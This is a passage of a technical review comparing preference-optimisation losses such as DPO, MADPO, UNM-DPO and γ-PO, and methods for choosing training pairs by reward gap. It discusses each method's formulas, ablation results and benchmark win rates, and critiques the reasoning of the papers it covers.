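The coefficient c falls smoothly from c_max, which is above 1, to c_min, which is below 1, as the size of the gap grows. It passes through 1 at the threshold t:

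c = c_min + ( c_max − c_min ) / ( 1 + [ ( c_max − 1 ) / ( 1 − c_min ) ] · exp( s · ( |g| − t ) ) ),

where s sets how sharp the change is.

With many labels on a weak pair, the loss is lowest at βh = c · g instead of at βh = g. If g is 0.5 and c is 4, the target becomes 2, so the loss trains the policy towards 88% agreement on a pair where Bradley-Terry gives 62%. As with KTO, this helps if the minority's labels are mistakes, but it overrides the minority's view if the disagreement is real.

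On the usual single labels, the weights reveal something else. The table holds c at 4.

| Reward model's gap g | Weight w |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.003 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.13 |

A negative g means that the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. MADPO gives almost no weight to a pair if the reward model mildly disagrees with its label, but raises the weight of a weak pair by at most 42% if they agree. The weighting that Rho calls amplification therefore mostly filters out labels that the reward model contradicts. The weight would explode for strongly contradicted labels, so Rho sets it to 1 when g ≤ −t. As a result, the pairs most likely to be mislabelled keep DPO's full weight.

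Damping lowers the target for strong pairs much less than the formula suggests. Rho's first theoretical result gives the target as c · g for every pair, but the proof of its second shows that this fails for strong pairs, because the exception leaves their minority labels at full weight. Their target falls by at most log 2, or about 0.69. For a pair with g = 8, the target cannot fall below about 7.3, however small c is.

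Rho tested MADPO on 97,712 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adapters, which update only a small set of added parameters. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 posts, making each comparison twice with the order swapped. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 30.9 to 35.0 points against DPO, 64.8 to 68.0 against IPO, and 2.2 to 11.3 against β-DPO.

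The ablation results match the arithmetic. Against the untrained model, plain DPO had a net win rate of 42.0% to 44.9%, a version with only damping had 48.3% to 52.4%, and a version with only amplification had 80.0% to 83.0%. The full method beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and roughly tied with it at the other temperatures.

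### Noise or information?

| | γ-PO | MADPO |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of strength | The policy's own reward gap | A separate reward model's gap |
| Weak pairs | Lower target | Higher weight if the label agrees with the reward model, lower if not |
| Strong pairs | Higher target | Slightly lower weight |
| Reason given | Weak labels may be wrong | Weak labels teach the most |

MADPO and γ-PO conflict only over weak pairs whose labels are probably right, whose influence MADPO increases and γ-PO reduces. Both methods reduce the influence of pairs that the policy or the reward model ranks opposite to the label (MADPO only up to its threshold), and wrongly labelled pairs are usually of this kind.

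Differences in the data may explain part of that disagreement. In the γ-PO experiments, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed the pair. A small gap in scores therefore meant that even the extremes were hard to tell apart. People labelled the Reddit pairs, making clear and doubtful choices in roughly equal numbers. For this data, a reward model trained on almost 98,000 comparisons can often identify which doubtful labels fit the general pattern, and the weak pairs that remain may be worth learning from.

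*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that pairs the policy misranks are often not worth extra weight in training. It multiplies DPO's loss by σ(βh) raised to the power 0.05, which shrinks the updates from misranked pairs. A pair's pull falls by 39% at an implied agreement of 1%, but by only 7% at 50%. This lifted the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. A reversed version, which favoured misranked pairs, did worse than DPO. The comparison is uneven, though, because the reversed version used an exponent of 1 and cut the pull of a pair at 99% implied agreement by 98%. It may have done worse only because it nearly removed well-ranked pairs from training.

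These results suggest that noise is the main problem, but none of them isolates it. Rho did not test a version that drops contradicted pairs without strengthening the others. The Reddit data include annotators' confidence in each choice, which could have served as an independent measure of strength, but Rho used these scores only to select the data. Running γ-PO and MADPO on the same pairs, with errors added only to the weak pairs, would settle the question. If noise explains the difference, MADPO's extra weight on weak pairs should help when their labels are clean and do harm as errors accumulate.

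### UNM-DPO: a margin and a scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues built their idea of noise that varies with the prompt into a loss, uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO). Each pair has a margin m equal to its strength label, from 1 to 3, and each prompt has a scale q, which is larger where preferences seem less certain. They tried two placements of the margin:

- advantage-only: −log σ( βh/q − m );
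- whole-residual: −log σ( (βh − m)/q ).

In the first formula, the expression inside σ is positive only when βh exceeds m · q, so an uncertain prompt needs a larger gap. In the second formula, the threshold stays at m, and the scale affects only how sharply the loss changes around it. For a "better" pair (m = 2) on a prompt with q = 2, the thresholds on βh are 4 and 2, which correspond to h = 80 and h = 40 at the paper's β of 0.05.

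Both versions reduce the pull of uncertain prompts. For m = 2 at the start of training, the pull at q = 2 is a quarter of the pull at q = 0.5 in the advantage-only version, and about a fifth in the whole-residual version. The advantage-only version measures the margin in units of noise, so it raises the threshold for uncertain prompts, which seems perverse. The whole-residual version measures the margin in units of reward.

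### When the data can reveal the scale

A single pair cannot determine the scale q, because many combinations of q and the gap h give the same value of (βh − m)/q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in the whole-residual version, several comparisons for the same prompt determine q if and only if the margins cannot all be written as differences between scores, with one score per response.

Suppose there are three responses, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they match the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and the scale q remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no set of scores matches them, and q can be found. The reward difference between a and c must equal the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, so adding the first two values of (βh − m)/q and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves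 −1/q. If the result is −0.5, q is 2.

Real data almost never meet this condition. Khorasani and colleagues found that 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 met it, and none in HelpSteer2, when they excluded comparisons of a response with itself. Even for those 12 prompts, the theorem assumes that the values of (βh − m)/q are known, but the data contain only labels.

They therefore estimate the scale indirectly. They divide the prompts into five groups, train five pilot models with strength margins, each on four of the groups, and measure βh for each pilot on the group left out of its training. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt, keeping q between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1. The fitted scale tends to be higher where the pilots fall short of the margin and lower where they exceed it. They freeze the network while the final policy trains.

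Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that a scale fitted in this way reflects how well the pilots did, which may have little to do with annotators' uncertainty. An earlier version tried to predict the annotators' disagreement directly. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement, but the policy trained with them won 54.4% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts. An improvement in the policy is therefore not evidence that the scale has captured noise.

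The best version also divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, as SimPO does with log-probabilities, but keeps the reference policy. This length-normalised, whole-residual version then multiplies the result by 18.2 (0.05 times the typical response length of 364.5 tokens) to keep the rewards on a similar scale.

### How much of the gain comes from strength

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and used the Skywork reward model to compare the trained model's answers with a DPO model's. The full method won 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65.3% on a separate 800, with slightly shorter answers. The second figure is fairer because they had used the 400 prompts to choose between variants. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the full method's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3%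 for SimPO.

The ablations add the ingredients separately. Each figure is a win rate against DPO.

| Training of the 8B model | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| All three | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |

On the 800 prompts, strength margins alone gain 4.8 points over an even score. Adding length normalisation gains another 1.8 points, and adding the learned scale after that gains 8.8 more. Without length normalisation, the scale adds only 1.1 points. Length normalisation and the scale evidently reinforce each other, so the gain can't be divided neatly between them. The pattern is similar on AlpacaEval, where DPO scores 16.4%, margins with length normalisation score 17.8%, and adding the scale raises that to 21.6%.

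Khorasani and colleagues offer a possible reason for the interaction. They prove in a simplified case that, without length normalisation, the fitting procedure gives a larger scale to prompts whose responses vary more in length, even if nothing else differs. Normalisation removes that distortion. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the 8B run with a scale but no length normalisation used a scale taken from 1-billion-parameter pilots.

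Strength margins look weaker still in other comparisons. Used alone, they gave a 1-billion-parameter model a win rate of only 50.6% on the 800 prompts. At 8 billion parameters, SimPO, which uses no strength labels, beat the combination of margins and length normalisation by 2.4 points. ODPO, with a margin of 0.75 times the label, had a win rate of 52.8%. Margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), which turns the label into a target probability and so gives each pair a finite gap, had a win rate of 45.8%.

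One of the experiments suggests how much these figures can vary by chance. Khorasani and colleagues also ran γ-PO on DPO's loss, but with their settings (a base margin of 0.02 and κ = 10) the margin can change by less than 0.0001 on any pair, so the loss is almost identical to DPO's. It still won 54.6% of comparisons with DPO at the smaller size, with a confidence interval of 51.3% to 57.9%, and 49.8% at the larger. The intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs, and nearly all the results come from one random seed. The 4.8 points for strength margins alone are about as large as this chance difference, while the 15.3 points for the full method are far larger.

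The full method also used much more training than DPO. Its final policy and the DPO model each had 150 updates, but its five pilots took another 1,133. No run combined the learned scale and length normalisation with the same margin for every pair. Such a run would use no strength labels in the final loss, so the difference between its result and 65.3% would measure what the grades contribute there.

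## Whether to train on weak pairs or strong ones

Margins and weights keep every pair in the training set but change how strongly each one affects training. A developer can instead leave the loss unchanged and drop some of the pairs, but researchers disagree about which ones. Some keep the pairs in which one response is clearly better, because those labels are more reliable. Others keep the pairs that are hard for a model to rank, because the model can learn more from them.

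### Pairs with a wide external gap

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the external reward gap in steps. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they had a model write 200 answers and scored them with ArmoRM, a public reward model. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so each prompt contributed one pair to each of 21 datasets. They used DPO to train four models on each dataset.

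Choosing the answer at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected answer was at μ + σ instead, the win rate was 34.6%. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the difference of almost 14 points must come from the rejected ones.

The narrow gap may have hurt because the reward model often gets the order of two such similar scores wrong. Or the rejected answers may have been too good. If scores follow a normal distribution, an answer at μ + σ is better than 84% of what the model writes, yet DPO trains the model to favour it less. Still, none of the 84 trained models did worse than the model it started from, so the models learned something even from the narrowest pairs.

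Pairs with the widest score gap also fell short of the best results. The usual recipe pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gave worse results as the number of answers rose from 5 to 200. Xiao, Ye and colleagues tracked training loss on six datasets and found it was lowest on these pairs, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so obviously bad that a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

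They recommend using the best of all the answers as the chosen response and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. The best of 200 averages about 2.7σ above it. The recommended pairs therefore have a gap of about 3.9σ, close to the 4σ gap in the best dataset. Pairing the best and worst of 200 would give a gap of about 5.5σ.

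A second experiment, in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used prompts that impose several constraints, such as a word limit. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response met each constraint, and the gap between two responses was the number of constraints on which they differed. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes and tested it on two sets of multi-turn conversations, SysBench and Multi-IF.

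| Gap in constraints | SysBench: constraints met | SysBench: instructions fully met | Multi-IF: first turn | Multi-IF: third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

Huang and colleagues write that wider gaps were consistently better, but on SysBench the two wider sets are level. Pairs that differ on a single constraint are the worst on every measure. Huang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by the judge, since one wrong verdict can turn a gap of one into a tie but cannot erase a gap of three.

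Their method also takes an unusual step before training. It reverses every constraint that the chosen response fails, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words", and the chosen response then satisfies the whole prompt. If they built all three sets this way, the comparison is cleaner, because the chosen responses were equally good by this measure and only the rejected ones differed. Their loss includes a margin that grows with the gap, but it only raises a pair's starting weight from 0.51 at a gap of one to 0.54 at a gap of three.

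### When a wide gap means a better chosen response

Most selection experiments don't control for the quality of the chosen response. In a dataset such as UltraFeedback, a pair with a gap of six points out of ten must have a chosen response that scores at least six, while a pair with a small gap may consist of two poor answers. Selecting pairs with wide gaps therefore tends to select good chosen responses as well.

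In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that wide quality gaps help mainly because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better. Results changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the chosen ones fixed, but improved consistently when they used better chosen responses with the same rejected ones. Results also improved when they raised the quality of both and kept the gap constant.

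They support this with a formula for DPO's optimum. Suppose the dataset draws its chosen responses from a distribution π_w and its rejected ones, independently, from π_l. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely relative to one equally common in both. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π_w, so the model learns to imitate the chosen responses and cannot surpass them.

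Doubling π_w has the same effect as halving π_l, so the formula alone does not favour the chosen side. Pan and colleagues' argument therefore also relies on the point that two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly and still lead to similar policies, provided they differ only where good responses are rare. Replacing one kind of bad answer with another then matters little, but replacing bad answers with good ones does matter because it raises π_l exactly where π_w is high. This fits the sharp drop that Xiao, Ye and colleagues saw when the rejected answers moved up to μ + σ. The quality of rejected responses seems to matter mainly when it is close to that of the chosen ones.

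### Two theorems about speed

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, offer a theoretical argument for wide gaps. They treat the policy as a lookup table, and call a pair wide if it passes a threshold e on two measures: the log-odds of the true preference and the policy's own log-ratio gap h. Their theorem puts an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient reached during training. One of the two terms in the bound contains the factor

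1 − k · s · [ 1 − σ(βe) · σ(−βe) ],

where s is the share of wide pairs among all possible pairs and k is how often training samples each of them, relative to uniform sampling. With s = 0.2 and βe = 2, the factor is 0.82 for uniform sampling and 0.64 when training samples wide pairs twice as often. The bound is then tighter, which Su and colleagues interpret as faster convergence.

The theorem as printed allows k only between 0 and 1. Values in that range would sample wide pairs less often than uniform sampling does, and would loosen the bound. The algebra supports the paper's conclusion only for k above 1.

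Even with that correction, the result gives little evidence about which data make a better model. A gradient can be small because the policy is good or because it has nothing left to learn from the remaining pairs. The theorem also favours pairs that the policy has already separated, and at the start of training no pair counts as wide because h is still zero.

A theorem in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* leads to nearly the opposite advice. It also assumes a lookup table, but it measures the distance from the best policy instead of the size of the gradient. At each step, a sampler picks the pair on which the policy's implicit reward gap is furthest from the true reward gap. With the best learning rates, this needs less than half as many steps as uniform sampling. A pair with a wide true gap is valuable only until the policy has learned it. The sampler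 needs the true rewards, which real preference data do not contain.

### Pairs that a model finds hard

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select the pairs that a model has separated least. They calculated the implicit reward gap for every pair in four datasets by comparing a Llama-3 model that had already been through DPO with an earlier checkpoint of it. They then used the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% before training. The table gives the trained model's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

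| Dataset | Pairs in full set | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

On all four datasets, training on hard pairs gave scores 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on random pairs. Each difference is about as large as the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the evidence is that the four datasets agree. In a separate test, reward models trained on the selected pairs were also better than those trained on random pairs, although training on the full set gave a higher overall score on three of the four datasets.

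Qi and colleagues justify the method by noting that DPO makes larger updates when the gap is small. But they calculate the gap with one model and train another, and at the start of training the second model gives every pair the same weight, regardless of the gap calculated with the first. The argument applies only if the same pairs also have small gaps under the second model later in training.

There is some evidence that different models rank preference pairs similarly. *Less is More* reports a strong correlation between the implicit gaps of two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recorded when each of 300 test pairs became correctly ordered during DPO training. The order in which models learned the pairs was similar across 40 runs with different training data and four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

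A bigger problem is that the method ranks gaps with their signs, so the "smallest" gaps are the most negative ones. These belong to the pairs that the selecting model orders against the label by the widest margin. The argument assumes that gaps are zero or positive, which would make the smallest ones close to zero. A DPO model trained by Chittepu and colleagues misordered 29% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. If the selecting model misorders even 10%, the chosen tenth will consist entirely of misordered pairs rather than close calls.

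### The same gap with the opposite advice

Gao and colleagues drop the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep. They split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure each model's loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. The loss falls as the signed gap h rises, so ranking pairs from highest loss to lowest also ranks them from smallest signed gap to largest.

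Selective DPO trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate was 27.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, against 15.1% and 18.2% for plain DPO. The plain DPO results come from Meng and colleagues, and the Selective DPO models also wrote longer answers, so these differences are not a clean measure of the method's effect. Runs with a shared training recipe are more convincing. In those, four models trained on two datasets all did better without the difficult pairs, and including those pairs in UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall, with ArmoRM as the judge.

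To test whether wrong labels were the main cause, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This did not help, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. However, the result only rules out a set in which most labels are wrong. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would make three quarters wrong. The set could still contain a harmful minority of errors, as well as ties on which neither label is useful.

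They argue instead that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Among Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. This supports their view, though a larger model might also be less harmed by a few bad labels.

The two papers' methods have not been compared fairly. Qi and colleagues include Selective DPO as a baseline and find it no better than random selection, but they keep only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues kept 50% and found that keeping too little left only the simplest pairs and hurt performance. The baseline may also differ from the original method, since Qi and colleagues describe it as using a reward model's uncertainty, which the original does not use.

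### Whether different gaps explain the disagreement

Arguments for training on strong pairs usually measure strength by the gap in an external reward, while those for hard pairs measure difficulty by a gap within the policy. A pair can therefore be both strong and hard. For example, if one response gets an obscure date wrong, the external reward may differ widely between the two responses even though the policy barely separates them.

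*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* tested both criteria on the same data. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models, mainly with SimPO, on a selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000. Selecting pairs with a large external gap helped, as did selecting pairs with a small policy gap. Selecting the pairs whose external gap most exceeded their policy gap worked best, with length-controlled win rates 2.5 and 6.2 points above those for random selection on the two models.

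This method ignores the sign of the policy's gap, which protects it from some bad labels. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gap gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, which would rank the pair near the top. Subtracting its absolute value gives 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4's judgements matched the reward model's labels more often on pairs selected without the sign.

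*Less is More* also combines the two gaps but selects pairs where both are large. It converts each gap to a probability that the label is right, then multiplies the resulting odds. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair ranks highly only if neither gap contradicts its label. Several models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way than when trained on the full set.

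The timing of the measurement removes part of this conflict.

| Study | Policy gap, and when it is measured | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins* | The model's own SimPO reward gap, before preference training | Gap near zero, with a large external gap |
| *Less is More* | A small model's gap, after DPO on a sample of the data | Large gap, with a large external gap |
| Gao and colleagues | The same kind of model's gap, after DPO on half the data | Largest gaps |
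| Qi and colleagues | Another model's gap, after its own preference training | Smallest gaps, including negative ones |

If the gap is near zero before preference training, the model does not strongly favour either response, so it still has something to learn from the pair. A large positive gap after training on other pairs means that the label agrees with what the model learned from them. A pair can meet both conditions, and such pairs may be the best ones to keep.

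The distinction between external and policy gaps reconciles much of the evidence, but not the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. Both groups rank pairs by a signed gap measured after training, but they keep opposite ends of the ranking. Their results may differ because Gao and colleagues trained the measuring models on the same dataset and Qi and colleagues did not. The two groups also kept different shares of the pairs. An experiment with one model to select pairs, one model to train, and equal numbers of easy, hard and random pairs could settle the conflict.

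### Raising the margin from one to five

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested five minimum rating gaps between chosen and rejected responses, in experiments from 2024. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, which in theory seeks a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time, and in practice is a repeated form of DPO. In each of three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated those answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. A chosen response needed a rating of at least 5, and the rejected response had to score lower by at least the minimum gap.

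| Minimum margin | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Chosen response written by GPT-4o | Average rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 30% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 30% | 3.39 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 38% | 2.01 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 38% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 35% | 0.92 |

The win rates stay within 2.4 points of one another and show no steady trend. With one run per margin and a standard error of up to 1.9 points on each raw win rate, the differences could all be due to chance.

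The gap may still have an effect despite the flat result, because the number of pairs also fell by a factor of 82. In batches of 32, one pass through the smallest set takes about 57 updates, against some 4,650 for the largest, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Each wide pair may improve the model far more, which would make up for there being fewer of them. Alternatively, most of the pairs may be redundant, so that any 1,815 would have worked as well. The results of Qi and colleagues make redundancy plausible, since a random tenth of each dataset came within 1.3 points of the full set or beat it. Training on a random sample of the same size would have separated the two explanations, but Tsai and colleagues did not do this.

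The sets also overlap, because a minimum margin of 1 admits wide pairs as well as narrow ones. In the first round, every pair that passes the strictest threshold also passes the loosest. No model is trained on narrow pairs alone, so the experiment tests whether adding narrow pairs to wide ones helps.

Who wrote the responses also changes with the margin, although the average rating of the chosen ones barely moves, from 5.8 to 6.0. At a margin of 1, 53% of the pairs compare two of the model's own answers, but at a margin of 5 only 14% do. The rest have a GPT-4o answer on one side. When that answer is the chosen one, the model learns partly by imitating GPT-4o, which is also the judge and the opponent in the final test. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's answers lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, and accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won lowered it to 38.0%.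 Both drops are more than twice the full range of win rates in the margin experiment, so a modest shift in who wrote the responses could hide an effect of the margin or be mistaken for one.

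## Benchmark comparisons of the losses and what they can show

Researchers usually compare preference losses by training the same model once with each loss on the same pairs, then scoring the resulting models on a public benchmark. The ranking depends on the pairs, the settings and the judge as well as the losses.

### Best-against-worst pairs on four models

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, which introduced γ-PO, contains one of the broader comparisons. Four instruction-tuned models each generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. The researchers scored the answers with ArmoRM, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained each model on its own pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

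| Loss | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2% | 21.3% | 50.2% | 23.2% |
| DPO | 46.8% | 22.5% | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| IPO | 38.3% | 24.0% | 61.3% | 25.1% |
| KTO | 34.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 32.6% |
| ORPO | 32.0% | 24.0% | 54.9% | 26.4% |
| SimPO | 54.3% | 29.3% | 70.9% | 33.3% |

SimPO scores highest on every model, but the ranking of the other losses varies by model. DPO leads IPO by 8.5 points on Llama-3 but trails it by 1.5 points on Mistral. KTO scores lowest of the five on Mistral but slightly higher than DPO on Qwen.

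Chance could explain much of the losses' ranking on Mistral. DPO raised Mistral's score by only 1.2 points, compared with 18.6 for Llama-3, so the losses had little room to differ. The standard errors for Mistral are 1.2 to 1.4 points, about as large as IPO's lead over DPO. They include only the variation from the choice of test prompts, and repeating the training with another random seed could shift the scores further.

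Settings probably matter too. Meng and colleagues had used the same recipe with Llama-3 and ArmoRM, and their IPO model scored 46.8% and their ORPO model 38.1%, which is 8.5 and 6.1 points higher than in the table. The two SimPO scores differ by only 0.6 points. With the higher score, IPO would tie with DPO on Llama-3.

The models also learned from different data because each generated its own answers, so a loss that suits one model's mistakes may not suit another's.

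The losses rank differently again on other measures. On Arena-Hard, DPO beats SimPO for Llama-3 (32.7% against 31.5%) and for Gemma (60.3% against 55.3%). On Mistral, KTO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points but raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.0% to 20.2%, so whether KTO helped depends on whether the win rate is corrected for length.

### Why these pairs say little about weak preferences

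Pairing the best and worst of five answers removes most close pairs. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, while two random answers differ by 1.1. About 28% of random pairs differ by less than half a standard deviation, but fewer than 1% of best-against-worst pairs do. The small gaps that remain therefore occur mainly on prompts where all five answers are about equally good.

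The γ-PO paper also reports that most pairs have a margin close to zero. But that margin is SimPO's own reward gap in a Mistral model, measured on a standard version of UltraFeedback, not the external reward gap from ArmoRM.

The table therefore compares the losses on pairs with mostly wide external gaps and one hard label each. No people judged the pairs, so agreement among people is unknown. Even if some pairs are weak, a single win rate for the whole dataset can't show how a loss responded to them.

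### One protocol for every loss

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, revised in 2026) set out to remove differences in training procedure. Every model went through ordinary fine-tuning, then preference training. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with several learning rates. For chat, they used UltraFeedback's own pairs, whose external gaps range from narrow to wide.

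ORPO needed the largest changes, because it normally combines both stages and has no β. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Fine-tuning first and then training on the odds term alone raised it to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the imitation term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4%.

The researchers then multiplied the difference in log-odds by β. In a setup with different fine-tuning data, tuning β added another 3.46 points. The abstract of the study's first version attributes this gain to β and the fine-tuning stage together, but in the experiments it came from tuning β alone. The separate fine-tuning stage had already added 9.3 points.

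This change also lets β control how ORPO responds to agreement between labels, as it already does in DPO. If each pair has many labels and a fraction p of them favour the same response, the odds term is now lowest when the ratio of that response's odds to the other's is (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). At 80% agreement, that ratio is 4 with β = 1 and 16 with β = 0.5, the best value for this model.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

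The study divides the losses into pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. Three of the pointwise losses are new here: APO-Zero (anchored preference optimisation), NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), which uses the same odds as ORPO.

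The chat columns below give length-controlled win rates, and the mathematics column gives average accuracy on six problem sets. Each mathematics pair contains a correct solution and an incorrect one, so the pairs are close to uniform in strength.

| Loss | Type | Llama-3.2-3B, chat | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
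| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the losses score nearly the same. On the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss scores at least 3.6 points higher than every pointwise loss, while the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of one another. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one separates the scores best, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest the test can produce.

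A test on eight losses can't rule out other differences between the groups. Comparisons that change only the type of loss are more convincing. ORPO and ASFT use the same odds, and ORPO scores 7.4 points higher on the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other scoring formulas. On mathematics, the pairwise version scored 0.2 to 2.4 points higher in all four comparisons.

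The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their ranking. On this account, the difference appears mainly at intermediate difficulty because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and can't make use of the capacity saved by avoiding these shifts on very hard ones. However, the study has no independent measure of difficulty, and its first version attributed the pattern to model size instead.

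The study did not test KTO or BPO. Both would count as pointwise, because their losses change when the log-ratios of the two responses move together. It is too early to rank them below DPO just because they are pointwise, especially as BPO did better than DPO on mathematics in its own paper.

The choice of loss can still affect benchmark scores. On Mistral-7B, IPO scores slightly higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 (24.5% against 23.1%), but SimPO scores higher on Arena-Hard (22.3% against 15.9%).

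### Tuned losses weight pairs more alike

The best settings for chat were far from the usual ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO did best at β = 0.003 and IPO at τ = 0.001, which sets a target gap of 500. At a gap of 100, DPO with this setting still gives a pair 85% of its starting weight, and IPO still pushes the gap wider with 80% of its starting strength. With β and τ at 0.1, DPO's weight would be almost zero and IPO would push strongly to narrow the gap.

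The study's first version proves more generally that, as β approaches zero, the updates from IPO and from pointwise losses such as APO-Zero point in the same direction as DPO's. Comparisons at very low β therefore reveal little about how the losses differ on strong and weak pairs.

This can't be the only reason for the similar scores. On mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO did best at the usual β of 0.1, and IPO still scored only 0.2 points lower.

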